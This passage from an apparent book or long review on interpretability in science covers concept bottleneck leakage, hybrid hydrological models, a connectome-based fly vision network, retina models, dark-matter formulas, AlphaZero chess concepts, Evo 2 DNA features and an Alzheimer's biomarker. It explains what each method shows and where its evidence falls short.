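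*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on 36,369 cases from a study of knee arthritis and on photographs of birds. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and they predicted the concepts with smaller errors than linear probes on ordinary networks did. This was expected, since the bottleneck models had been trained to predict the concepts.

A person who disagrees with a concept score can overwrite it, and f then computes a new answer. If the model misses a bone spur, a radiologist can set the bone spur score to 1 and see whether the grade changes. This is an intervention like those on Llama's sums, but nobody has to search for the right place to intervene.

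The concepts can only mean what their labels mean. The bird labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with the majority label for each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. A high score for "black wings" therefore indicates that the bird belongs to a species with black wings, even if its own wings are out of sight. The knee labels, by contrast, describe the individual X-ray.

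### What else the scores can carry

A score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose that crows and ravens both have black wings, and that a jointly trained model gives crows a score of 0.99 for black wings and ravens 0.90. Both scores are nearly correct, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart, although having black wings doesn't distinguish them. Researchers call this leakage. It also makes corrections go wrong, because someone who sees 0.90 for a raven and raises it to 1 will change the answer to "crow".

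*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage using artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the answer. A model with ordinary concept scores still reached high accuracy.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* reports that rounding each score to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to nearly 50%, the level expected from guessing.

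*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the answer from leakage about other concepts, such as a "black wings" score that also reflects the shape of the beak. It treats models with rounded scores as free of leakage by definition, provided the concept encoder learns without reference to the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) suggested that leakage may remain whatever form the scores take. Both can be right, because a rounded score can still carry extra information through its mistakes. For example, if a jointly trained model wrongly scores ravens as not having black wings, f can learn to recognise ravens by that error.

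The name "bottleneck" is somewhat misleading, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues. A representation is sufficient if it contains all the information about a concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Training a score to predict its concept rewards sufficiency but does not enforce minimality.

One can test for leakage by scrambling the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on a task with ten classes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test to a new design that models how concepts depend on one another, and found no sign of leakage. An earlier kind of model, which doesn't need people to label the concepts, leaked strongly because its label predictor could recover the class from the exact size of the concept scores.

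### Training a model to accept corrections

Preventing all leakage limits what a model can predict when its list of concepts is incomplete. If two species differ only in a feature that isn't on the list, a strict bottleneck can't distinguish them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a useful model then needs some other source of information, and that using it is harmless as long as corrections still work.

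The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss that penalizes wrong answers when the correct concepts replace all of the model's own scores. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on a bird task with only 22 concepts, using a model with 500 additional internal values that had no assigned meaning. The model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and predicted the concepts almost equally well. Its accuracy rose as more concepts were corrected.

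In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without rewarding it for predicting concepts, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with the correct concepts some of the time. After training, those neurons distinguished images with and without their concept fairly well, scoring 80.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Consistently using a neuron for the same concept was enough to give it much of that concept's meaning.

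Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights each model gave for every species, to check whether the leaky model used concepts as a strict one does. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, nearly as many as for two strict models trained from different starting points (4.45). Without the extra training term, only 2.01 matched. But this comparison ignores the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights. The leaky model's advantage of 26 percentage points presumably comes largely from the 500 unnamed values, so the named concepts keep their meaning but explain only part of the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a strict model with missing concepts also gives a partial explanation, and a less accurate answer.

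People rarely correct every concept, however, and correcting only some of them can make the final prediction worse. Suppose a model estimates the flows in our two pipes as 4 and 3 litres a minute when they are really 3 and 4. Its total of 7 is right because the errors cancel. If someone corrects only the first estimate, the total becomes 6. Correcting the second as well brings it back to 7.

An unnamed value can cause an error that remains after every estimate has been corrected. Suppose the true values are 3 and 4, but the model estimates 4 and 4 and an unnamed value subtracts 1. The total is 7, which is correct. Correcting the first estimate to 3 changes the total to 6, which is wrong even though both estimates are now right.

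Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting only some of a model's concepts can do arbitrarily large harm, even in models that come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. They then trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss was at some point higher than before any correction.

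Their remedy is a second term, which penalises every correction that increases the loss:

average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%, and accuracy hardly changed (78.2% before and 78.1% after). Both shares of harmful orders make the problem look worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the loss rises by any amount. The largest increase in loss along the way averaged 0.0054 without the new term and 0.0004 with it. The concept scores were slightly less accurate than in a model trained with neither term.

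### A network that adjusts a process model

Hydrologists can build in a whole process model, which is a stronger kind of structure. Its parameters, such as how fast a water store drains, usually stay fixed, but in a hybrid model a neural network can change them every day.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, built such hybrids for 669 catchments in Great Britain. Each day, the model works as follows:

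1. An LSTM reads the recent weather and some fixed facts about the catchment.
2. It outputs a value for each parameter of the process model.
3. The process model uses these values to move water between its stores and into the river.

Training compares only the predicted river flow with measurements. It adjusts the LSTM and leaves the process model's equations as the researchers wrote them.

They scored the predictions by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

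NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the river's average flow every day scores 0. Predictions that are consistently too high or too low score worse, even if they correlate perfectly with the actual flow.

To find out how much the built-in structure matters, the researchers compared three process models. The first was sound and similar to a model hydrologists have used for decades. The second was a single bucket. The third was deliberately absurd. It sent rain first into the store for slow groundwater flow, then into a store for faster flow below the surface, and only then into the soil, from which it reached the river.

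| Process model | Median NSE alone | Median NSE with the LSTM | Correlation of its "soil moisture" with ERA5-Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound structure | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Absurd structure | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

An LSTM without any process model scored 0.87, and none of the structures improved on it. The single bucket did better than the sound model. Even the absurd hybrid did better in 60% of the catchments than the sound model did without a network.

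### Why the absurd model did so well

A store with adjustable parameters limits the total amount of water released but leaves the network largely free to control the timing. The single bucket releases S/k each day, where S is the water it holds and k is a parameter that the LSTM can set anywhere between 1 and 500. With 100 mm in the bucket, the LSTM can therefore produce any outflow from 0.2 to 100 mm. If it predicts from the weather that the river will carry 5 mm today, it can set k to 20. If it predicts 2 mm for tomorrow and 95 mm remain, it can set k to 47.5.

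In the absurd model, the LSTM also had to route water through two unnecessary stores. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that training pushed the stores' drainage times to the lowest values allowed, so water passed through as quickly as possible. They suspect that wider limits would have raised the score further.

The structures did impose one real restriction, that water can't appear or vanish. The LSTM alone scored below zero in only 3 catchments, but the hybrid with the sound structure did so in 44. In 37 of those 44, the process model had also done especially badly by itself, which suggests faulty rainfall or evaporation data. An LSTM can learn to compensate for a gauge that records too little rain, but a model that conserves water can't add the missing water. The bucket may have partly avoided this problem, because one of its two parameters let the LSTM scale the evaporation up or down.

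The correlations with soil moisture are weak evidence for the sound model's structure, because the absurd model did almost as well. The sound model's soil store reached a correlation of 0.86 without any soil moisture data in training, and the absurd model's reached 0.85, although water got there only after passing through the groundwater. All three models receive the same rain and evaporation, so almost any store that fills and dries out will rise and fall at roughly the right times. A correlation is evidence for a structure only to the extent that it exceeds what a wrong structure achieves. If the researchers had tested only the sound model, its 0.86 would have looked like good evidence. The sound process model without an LSTM also reached 0.86, so the network hadn't improved its soil moisture.

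### The case for hybrids

A hybrid model estimates soil moisture directly, in a named store with a unit. The probe that Lees and colleagues fitted to a plain LSTM did slightly better, with a median correlation of 0.90, but fitting it required soil moisture data. This is a minor requirement when such data exist, as Acuña Espinoza and colleagues admit, because a linear probe needs few examples. But a probe cannot be fitted for a quantity that nobody has measured or estimated.

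There is also some evidence that the LSTM used the sound structure as its designers intended. The soil store in the hybrid had a median correlation of 0.96 with the soil store in the same process model run without a network. In one catchment, the parameters varied plausibly with the seasons, with the soil holding back more water in dry periods. In another, most of them jumped around from day to day. The LSTM had raised the NSE much more there, from 0.73 to 0.90, and the researchers think it was compensating for processes missing from the process model, which it could do only by changing the parameters.

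They conclude that a sound structure keeps some of its meaning and that the remaining advantage of hybrid models is access to such untrained variables. They also doubt that a more elaborate process model would help much, because with enough stores and adjustable flows between them, it would come to resemble an LSTM.

### Measuring how hard the network works

If a process model were perfect, its parameters could stay constant and the LSTM would have nothing to do. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, use this idea to measure how much an LSTM works against the structure it has been given. Their measure is entropy, which describes how widely a set of values is spread:

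H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of the value x. For a parameter that varies evenly over a range of width w, the entropy is log w. It is 0 for a width of 1, −2.3 for a width of 0.1 and −4.6 for a width of 0.01, so lower entropy means less variation. A constant has an entropy of minus infinity.

They first tried this on artificial rivers, whose flow they generated from a single store with known parameters. When they attached an LSTM to the correct model, it kept all three parameters practically constant and recovered their true values (0.8, 1.2 and 24). When they attached it to a model with the wrong drainage formula, or with a second store that the rivers didn't have, it kept changing the parameters but still predicted the flow almost perfectly. When they gave the correct model an unnecessary fourth parameter, the LSTM set it to zero.

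The entropy of the parameters was a misleading way to rank these models. An unnecessary parameter that hardly varies makes the joint entropy more negative, so the model with four parameters looked better than the true one. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden state, which had ten numbers in every model. The true model now had the lowest entropy, followed by models that contained it as a special case, then an LSTM with no process model, and then the models with a wrong structure. On this reading, a structure that lowers the entropy below that of the plain LSTM has made the task easier.

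On the real British catchments, the structures mostly made it harder. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of them. The median entropies were:

| Model | Median entropy of the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | −151.2 |
| Absurd hybrid | −128.2 |
| Sound hybrid | −113.1 |
| Single-bucket hybrid | −111.0 |

The absurd structure apparently required less work from the LSTM than the sound one. To see why, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues looked at the parameters in one catchment where the absurd hybrid had the lowest entropy of any model. The LSTM had effectively removed two of the three stores, leaving roughly a single bucket with a delay. It kept the amount of water in the groundwater store nearly constant, so water passed straight through. It also made the capacity of the soil store follow its contents. If the soil holds 80 mm and the LSTM sets its capacity to 80 mm, any new water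 spills out at once.

The LSTM also altered the sound model in the same catchment, leaving the groundwater store unused and sending most of the water through the fast-flow store. The process model had already predicted this river well by itself, and nobody could have detected the change by looking at the predicted flow. This weakens the case for reading off variables that a hybrid was not trained to predict, because a store whose capacity changes every day to match its contents no longer models soil.

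### Does low entropy mean good physics?

An anonymous referee for *Hydrology and Earth System Sciences* objected to this use of entropy. "Entropy measures variability, not correctness", the referee wrote in *Review for HESS manuscript*. Parameters may have to vary because the data are noisy or because the river itself is variable. A network can also reach a low entropy by routing information around a faulty part of the model, which doesn't make the model realistic. The referee added that entropy doesn't measure one of the main benefits of physics, that causes have the right effects. For instance, a process model can guarantee that higher temperatures increase evaporation, which matters for predictions about a future climate.

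In a second report, the referee repeated that low entropy doesn't show that a structure is right, and high entropy doesn't show that it is wrong. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues answered in *Author's response* that every model in the comparison has an identical LSTM, so differences in entropy must come from the process model. They pointed to the artificial rivers, where they had used entropy to identify the true structure from the flow alone, even though the wrong structures predicted equally well. They also described entropy as one diagnostic tool among several, not a general measure of physical adequacy.

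The referee's main point seems right, and the study itself provides some of the best evidence for it. In one catchment, the absurd hybrid had the lowest entropy even though the LSTM had cancelled most of its structure. The published paper acknowledges that low entropy doesn't automatically mean the network has preserved the structure, and recommends inspecting the parameters too. The artificial rivers are also an easy case, because their data contain no noise and one of the candidate models is exactly true.

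High entropy is not a clear sign either. The referee had warned against letting the LSTM change every parameter, so Álvarez Chaves and colleagues added a version of the sound model in which it could change only one. This version predicted the flow only slightly better than the process model alone, and its entropy was higher than when all eight parameters could vary. They explain that the LSTM had only one parameter through which to correct the whole model. But with the other seven fixed, it was also far less able to cancel stores. Entropy therefore reflects how difficult it is for the LSTM to work with a structure, not how much of the structure survives.

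The referee also proposed a more direct test: training the models on soil moisture, snow and evaporation as well as river flow, to see whether the one with the absurd structure still performs as well as the others. An LSTM that makes the soil's capacity follow its contents might then predict soil moisture less accurately. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues agreed that training on several quantities is the better way to build a realistic hybrid, but left the experiment for later work.

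## What have researchers learned by matching internal values to a process?

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues could compare their hybrids' soil stores only with another model's estimates, because nobody measures all the water in a catchment's soil. Neuroscientists can compare a model's values with recordings of individual cells' activity. For parts of the fruit fly's brain, they also have electron microscope images that show which neurons connect to which. The images don't show how quickly a neuron responds or how strong its connections are, so the wiring alone doesn't determine what each cell does.

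### A network wired like a fly's visual system

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network in which each unit stands for one neuron in the fly's motion pathways. Two units connect only if the real neurons do, and the number of synapses (contact points) between two neurons sets the relative strength of their connection. The researchers used chemical data on the cells to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, but cells of the same type share parameters, so only 734 numbers had to be learned. These were each type's response speed and resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types.

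The researchers then trained the network to estimate the motion in videos. A small decoder produced the estimate from the neurons' activity at a single moment. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, which the decoder couldn't do, so the simulated neurons had to. The researchers trained 50 versions of the network without using recordings from real neurons, then compared them with recordings from 26 published studies.

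Some neurons respond more strongly when light gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. The median response across the networks had the right preference for all 32 cell types whose preference is known from experiments. Networks with the same wiring but random values for the 734 parameters also predicted these preferences accurately, so training the networks to detect motion contributed little to this result. The fly's preferences apparently follow from its wiring, in particular from which connections excite and which inhibit.

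Training mattered more for the T4 and T5 cells, the first in the pathway to respond to motion in a particular direction. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to dark ones. The trained networks reproduced this, and correctly predicted that the cells that provide input to T4 and T5 don't distinguish directions. Networks with random parameters did poorly here, as did trained networks given only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells. A cell needs lopsided input from several points in the visual field to detect direction. The networks predicted direction selectivity for only 12 of the 19 cell types with such input, so their predictions didn't simply reproduce this obvious feature of the wiring.

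Even the full wiring and the task together didn't leave a single solution. When Lappalainen and colleagues grouped the 50 networks by the behaviour of one subtype, T4c, they found three groups:

| Direction that T4c prefers | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward (as in real flies) | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The correct group performed best, but its error was only about 0.4% lower than that of the reversed group, so task error alone would be weak evidence for choosing between them. The reversed networks also had the light and dark preferences of two of T4's inhibitory inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, the wrong way round, so they detected motion by a different mechanism. Measuring the preferred direction of T4c in a real fly rules out the reversed networks, and the remaining networks have the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9 too. An experiment can settle the choice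 here because there are few alternatives, whereas nonlinear independent component analysis has infinitely many solutions.

Sparse wiring probably helps to limit the alternatives. The researchers tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, where they knew the true activity of every neuron. They built a second network with the same connections, trained it on the same task and compared the activity of its neurons with that of the originals. The median correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when they had 80%. When the second network was also given noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the median correlation was above 0.9 at every level of connectivity.

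The fly network also made mistakes, such as predicting that a brief flash of light would raise the voltage of a cell called Tm4, when the flash actually lowers it. Its most interesting predictions are about cells whose role nobody had established. Five of these cell types, including one called TmY3, may respond to the motion of bright edges. TmY3 receives no input from the known motion detectors, so it could belong to a second, parallel pathway. Each unit in the network has represented a particular cell from the start, so experimenters know which cells to record from to test these predictions.

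### Interneurons in the retina

In the fly network, the researchers assigned the units to cells in advance. Researchers can use models of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to test whether a match between units and cells emerges from training. Interneurons in the middle of the retina process the signals from the light receptors and pass them to ganglion cells, which send the result to the brain as electrical spikes.

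Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, fitted two-stage models to 40 minutes of ganglion cell responses to white noise, a randomly varying pattern of light. These models predicted the spikes 53% better than classical one-stage models, and their internal units resembled bipolar cells, a type of interneuron, in properties such as the area of the image they respond to. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, fitted a three-layer network to responses to natural scenes. Individual units in such networks correlated highly with real interneurons, whose responses the researchers had recorded separately and never used in training.

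These results are evidence that a network trained to predict a circuit's output can learn intermediate values like the circuit's own. The researchers built in the layers, but they fitted the network only to the cells at the end of the chain. The weakness is that somebody has to match units to interneurons, and the best of many units will match to some extent by chance, as with the LSTM features and the snowpack.

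A model's internal values may also match the process only for the kind of images used in training. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina* compared several types of model on white noise and on naturalistic films. No model trained on one kind of image could accurately predict the retina's responses to the other. This may be because the retina adapts to the images it receives, but a model that had captured the whole mechanism would adapt in the same way.

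Researchers have nevertheless begun to use model units in place of cells they haven't recorded. *Classification and analysis of retinal interneurons by computational structure under natural scenes* fitted a two-layer network to the responses of mouse amacrine cells, which are inhibitory interneurons. It then grouped the cells by which model units drove them, treating these units as analogous to bipolar cells. This might reveal cell types that the responses alone would not, but only if the model units behave like bipolar cells.

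### A formula for the density of dark matter

Cosmologists can simulate how gravity gathers dark matter into halos, but have no exact formula for how much matter surrounds a halo with given neighbours. Cranmer and colleagues looked for one using the kind of graph network whose messages had turned out to represent forces. They took a simulation with 215,854 halos and connected those within 50 distance units of each other (each unit is about 3 million light years). They trained the network to predict each halo's overdensity, δ, which is the density around it minus the average, divided by the average, so a value of 1 means twice the average density.

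A formula designed by hand served as a comparison. It adds up the mass of all neighbours within 20 units and adjusts the result for the halo's own mass:

δ ≈ C₁ + (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ) · eᵢ, with eᵢ = Σ Mⱼ

Here Mᵢ is the mass of the halo, Mⱼ is the mass of a neighbour, and the C's are constants fitted to the data. After training with a sparsity penalty, the network's messages seemed to contain only one informative number. Symbolic regression on this number and on the node model gave

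δ ≈ C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where rᵢⱼ is the distance to the neighbour. The average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for the hand-designed formula and 0.421 for predicting the same density everywhere. Part of the improvement is easy to understand. The hand-designed formula counts a neighbour at 19 units as much as one at 1 unit and ignores one at 21, while in the new formula a neighbour's influence fades gradually with distance. The new formula also has seven adjustable constants instead of three, so it would be surprising if it didn't fit better.

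A stronger test was to hide the densest halos. The researchers removed all those with δ above 1, a fifth of the data, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula again. It had the same form as before. These are the average errors:

| | Halos used for fitting | Dense halos held out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate on halos like those it was trained on, but its error more than doubled on the dense ones, while the formula's hardly changed. The formula therefore seems to describe something real about the halos. But it describes the network poorly, because their predictions for the dense halos must have differed by at least 0.05 on average to produce such different errors. The search for short formulas evidently discarded details of the network's calculation that were useful only for the halos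 it was trained on.

Cranmer and colleagues also repeated the search without giving the network any masses. The resulting formula uses the relative speeds of neighbouring halos where the first formula uses mass. Its error was 0.120, almost the same as that of the hand-designed formula, which needs the masses. They suggest that speed can stand in for mass because heavier halos accelerate their neighbours more. This could be useful because astronomers can observe velocities more directly than masses.

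The formulas were new to cosmologists, but gravity is the only force in the simulation, so they summarise a consequence of gravity that nobody had worked out rather than a new law of nature. The researchers call some of the differences from the hand-designed formula "less clear", such as why the halo's own mass appears in the denominator, and left their interpretation for later work. A formula can predict well for years before anyone can explain it, as Kepler's ellipses did.

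### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

People know all the rules of chess but not everything about how to play it well. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its internal values, although it had never seen a human game. The researchers learned about AlphaZero this way, but they couldn't learn much about chess, because they had to know a concept before they could look for it.

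Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for ideas that AlphaZero has and human players lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and searched for a direction v in the network's values that separates them:

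minimise Σ |vₖ|, such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

z⁺(t) is the list of the network's values t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) is the same list for a rejected continuation. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero. The method also needs some margin between the two sides, because otherwise an all-zero v would qualify. A direction that meets these conditions is a candidate for whatever the plan was meant to increase. For plans that prevent something, the inequality reverses.

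Most candidates were of no use, because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers narrowed them down as follows:

1. They used only positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself about the best move.
2. They collected further positions that satisfied the same inequalities for v, and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them.
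3. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the others, to see whether it improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
4. They kept v only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games.

Selecting for concepts that a student could learn removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of those left. This comparison is a rather indirect test of whether a concept is new to people, because AlphaZero's games may simply reach kinds of position that are rare in human games.

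Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
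| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The improvement is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is suggestive for so small a group but doesn't make chance as unlikely an explanation as the reported figure would.

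It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The student network experiment included a control trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmaster study had no equivalent. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious ideas. A control group would settle the question, but it would be hard to recruit because there are very few world champions.

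One of the puzzles illustrates such an idea. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but their combination surprised even a world champion.

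The grandmasters saw only positions and moves selected partly using v, not v itself. Their improvement is evidence that strong players can learn something from these examples. It doesn't show whether AlphaZero itself uses v when it plans, which would take an intervention to test.

### Viral DNA and bacterial family trees

Biologists have labelled genomes in great detail, so they can compare a DNA model's internal values with much that is already known. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained a model to predict the next letter of DNA, using 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life and no labels. They broke its internal values into features with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were especially active on known elements. They found some for genes, for the boundaries of the coding segments within genes,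 and for helices and sheets in the encoded proteins. Features that marked the structure of human genes also did so in the woolly mammoth genome, which wasn't in the training data. This is a fairly easy test, because mammoth genes are much like those of other mammals.

One feature responded to prophages, which are viral genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA. It also responded to spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as part of their CRISPR defence system. To test whether the model had memorised the viruses, the researchers replaced the spacers with scrambled DNA that belongs to no virus, and the feature still responded. This mistake was more informative than another correct match would have been, because it suggests the model had learned that whatever lies between these repeats tends to be viral.

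Later tests showed the feature is less reliable than the first examples suggested. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, applied it to many more genomes. In some it marked the prophages cleanly, while in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated regions. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier trained on Evo 2's internal values. The feature had also responded to some regions that standard software doesn't label as viral but that contain genes typical of prophages. These could be overlooked prophages, but given the noise in other genomes, that would need independent confirmation.

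Evolutionary relatedness is a more abstract target, because no single stretch of DNA records how closely two species are related. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, examined more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The researchers already had a family tree for these species, based on mutations in 120 genes. To avoid simply comparing similar genes, they sampled random regions from each genome, ran them through Evo 2 and averaged the internal values for each species. They then trained a linear map from these averages to ten dimensions, so that the angle between two species would match their distance on the tree.

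The correlation with the true distances was 0.98. For whole branches of the tree that the researchers had left out of training, it was about 0.9, so the map hadn't just memorised the species. The model must be able to recognise something about a species from almost any part of its genome. Goodfire suggests that it does this partly through "style", such as how often a genome uses the letters G and C or particular three-letter codes. The frequencies of combinations of up to four letters alone predicted a species' position in the ten dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9, which supports this suggestion.

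Biologists already knew that related species share such habits. The match therefore shows that Evo 2 tracks them, presumably because they help it predict the next letter, but it adds little to what is known about evolution. As with the soil moisture probes and the rain record, a simpler explanation is possible: letter frequencies alone might predict the distances on the tree about as well, in which case the model's contribution would be small. That comparison would be easy to run and more informative than the 0.98.

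### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

A stronger result would be a biological fact first noticed inside a model and then confirmed elsewhere. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* comes fairly close, though the confirmation so far is statistical, with no laboratory experiment. It studies Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that takes DNA and its methylation as input. Methylation is a chemical mark that affects how cells use their genes. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from these fragments. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

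Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so the researchers expected the classifier to depend mainly on methylation. Probes showed that Pleiades represented both a DNA fragment's methylation and its length. But when the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis, nine accounted for most of it, and all nine correlated strongly with length. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths, but according to Goodfire, nobody had studied them systematically in Alzheimer's.

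The researchers then built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone, without using Pleiades. From 2,478 possible measurements, they kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. They built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cells the fragments came from, and tested them all on 25 people from a separate study. Each score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

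| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cells of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The classifier based on fragment length did better than guessing, but the other two may not have. With only 25 people, the intervals are wide and overlap substantially, so the ranking could change in a larger group. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's data, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any brain disease.

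Looking inside the model helped the researchers choose which of many possible signals to test first, but it couldn't show why the signal works. Goodfire notes that fragment length might reflect the disease itself or something else that differed between the groups, such as how the data were collected. A model trained on the same samples would learn either kind of signal equally easily.

### Quantities without a name

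Fragment length was easy to recognise because biologists already measure it. Researchers hope that protein models will also teach them things biologists don't already know. *InterPLM* (2024) suggests that these models may predict some properties from patterns that people have not found, and Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, write of "studying the model to study the biology". In AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope*, researchers trace the calculations inside protein models to look for parts of a protein that matter for its function. But researchers usually identify a feature by comparing it with a list of known labels, which won't include a quantity that nobody has thought of.

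Such a quantity can also be mistaken for a familiar one. Suppose nobody had thought of energy, and a neuron held x² + v², the energy of a mass on a spring with position x and speed v. If x² and v² vary independently and by the same amount across the data, the neuron's correlation with v² is 0.71. A researcher who knew only about position and speed might well label it a noisy speed neuron, when the supposed noise was x², the other term in the energy. Something similar happened with Othello, although the concepts there were already familiar. Linear probes for black and white discs did poorly until Nanda and colleagues tried "mine" and "yours".

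Researchers can work with an unnamed quantity if it has a formula or some simple property that sets it apart. They could also notice the energy neuron without having a name for it, because its value stays the same during any one swing while x and v keep changing. The sum eᵢ in the dark-matter formula has no name, but anyone can calculate it for a new halo and check whether it predicts the density.

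The chess concepts have neither, so they can be explained only through examples and words. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in words will make a new concept sound like existing ones, because words are tied to ideas people already have. They describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by placing the pieces better, but this description would fit a great deal of good chess. They also drew a graph of how the concept relates to named ones and found a link to "space", the amount of the board a player controls, but this shows only which named concepts it is related to. After studying the examples, one grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to two of four, although the researchers concede that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles have in common.
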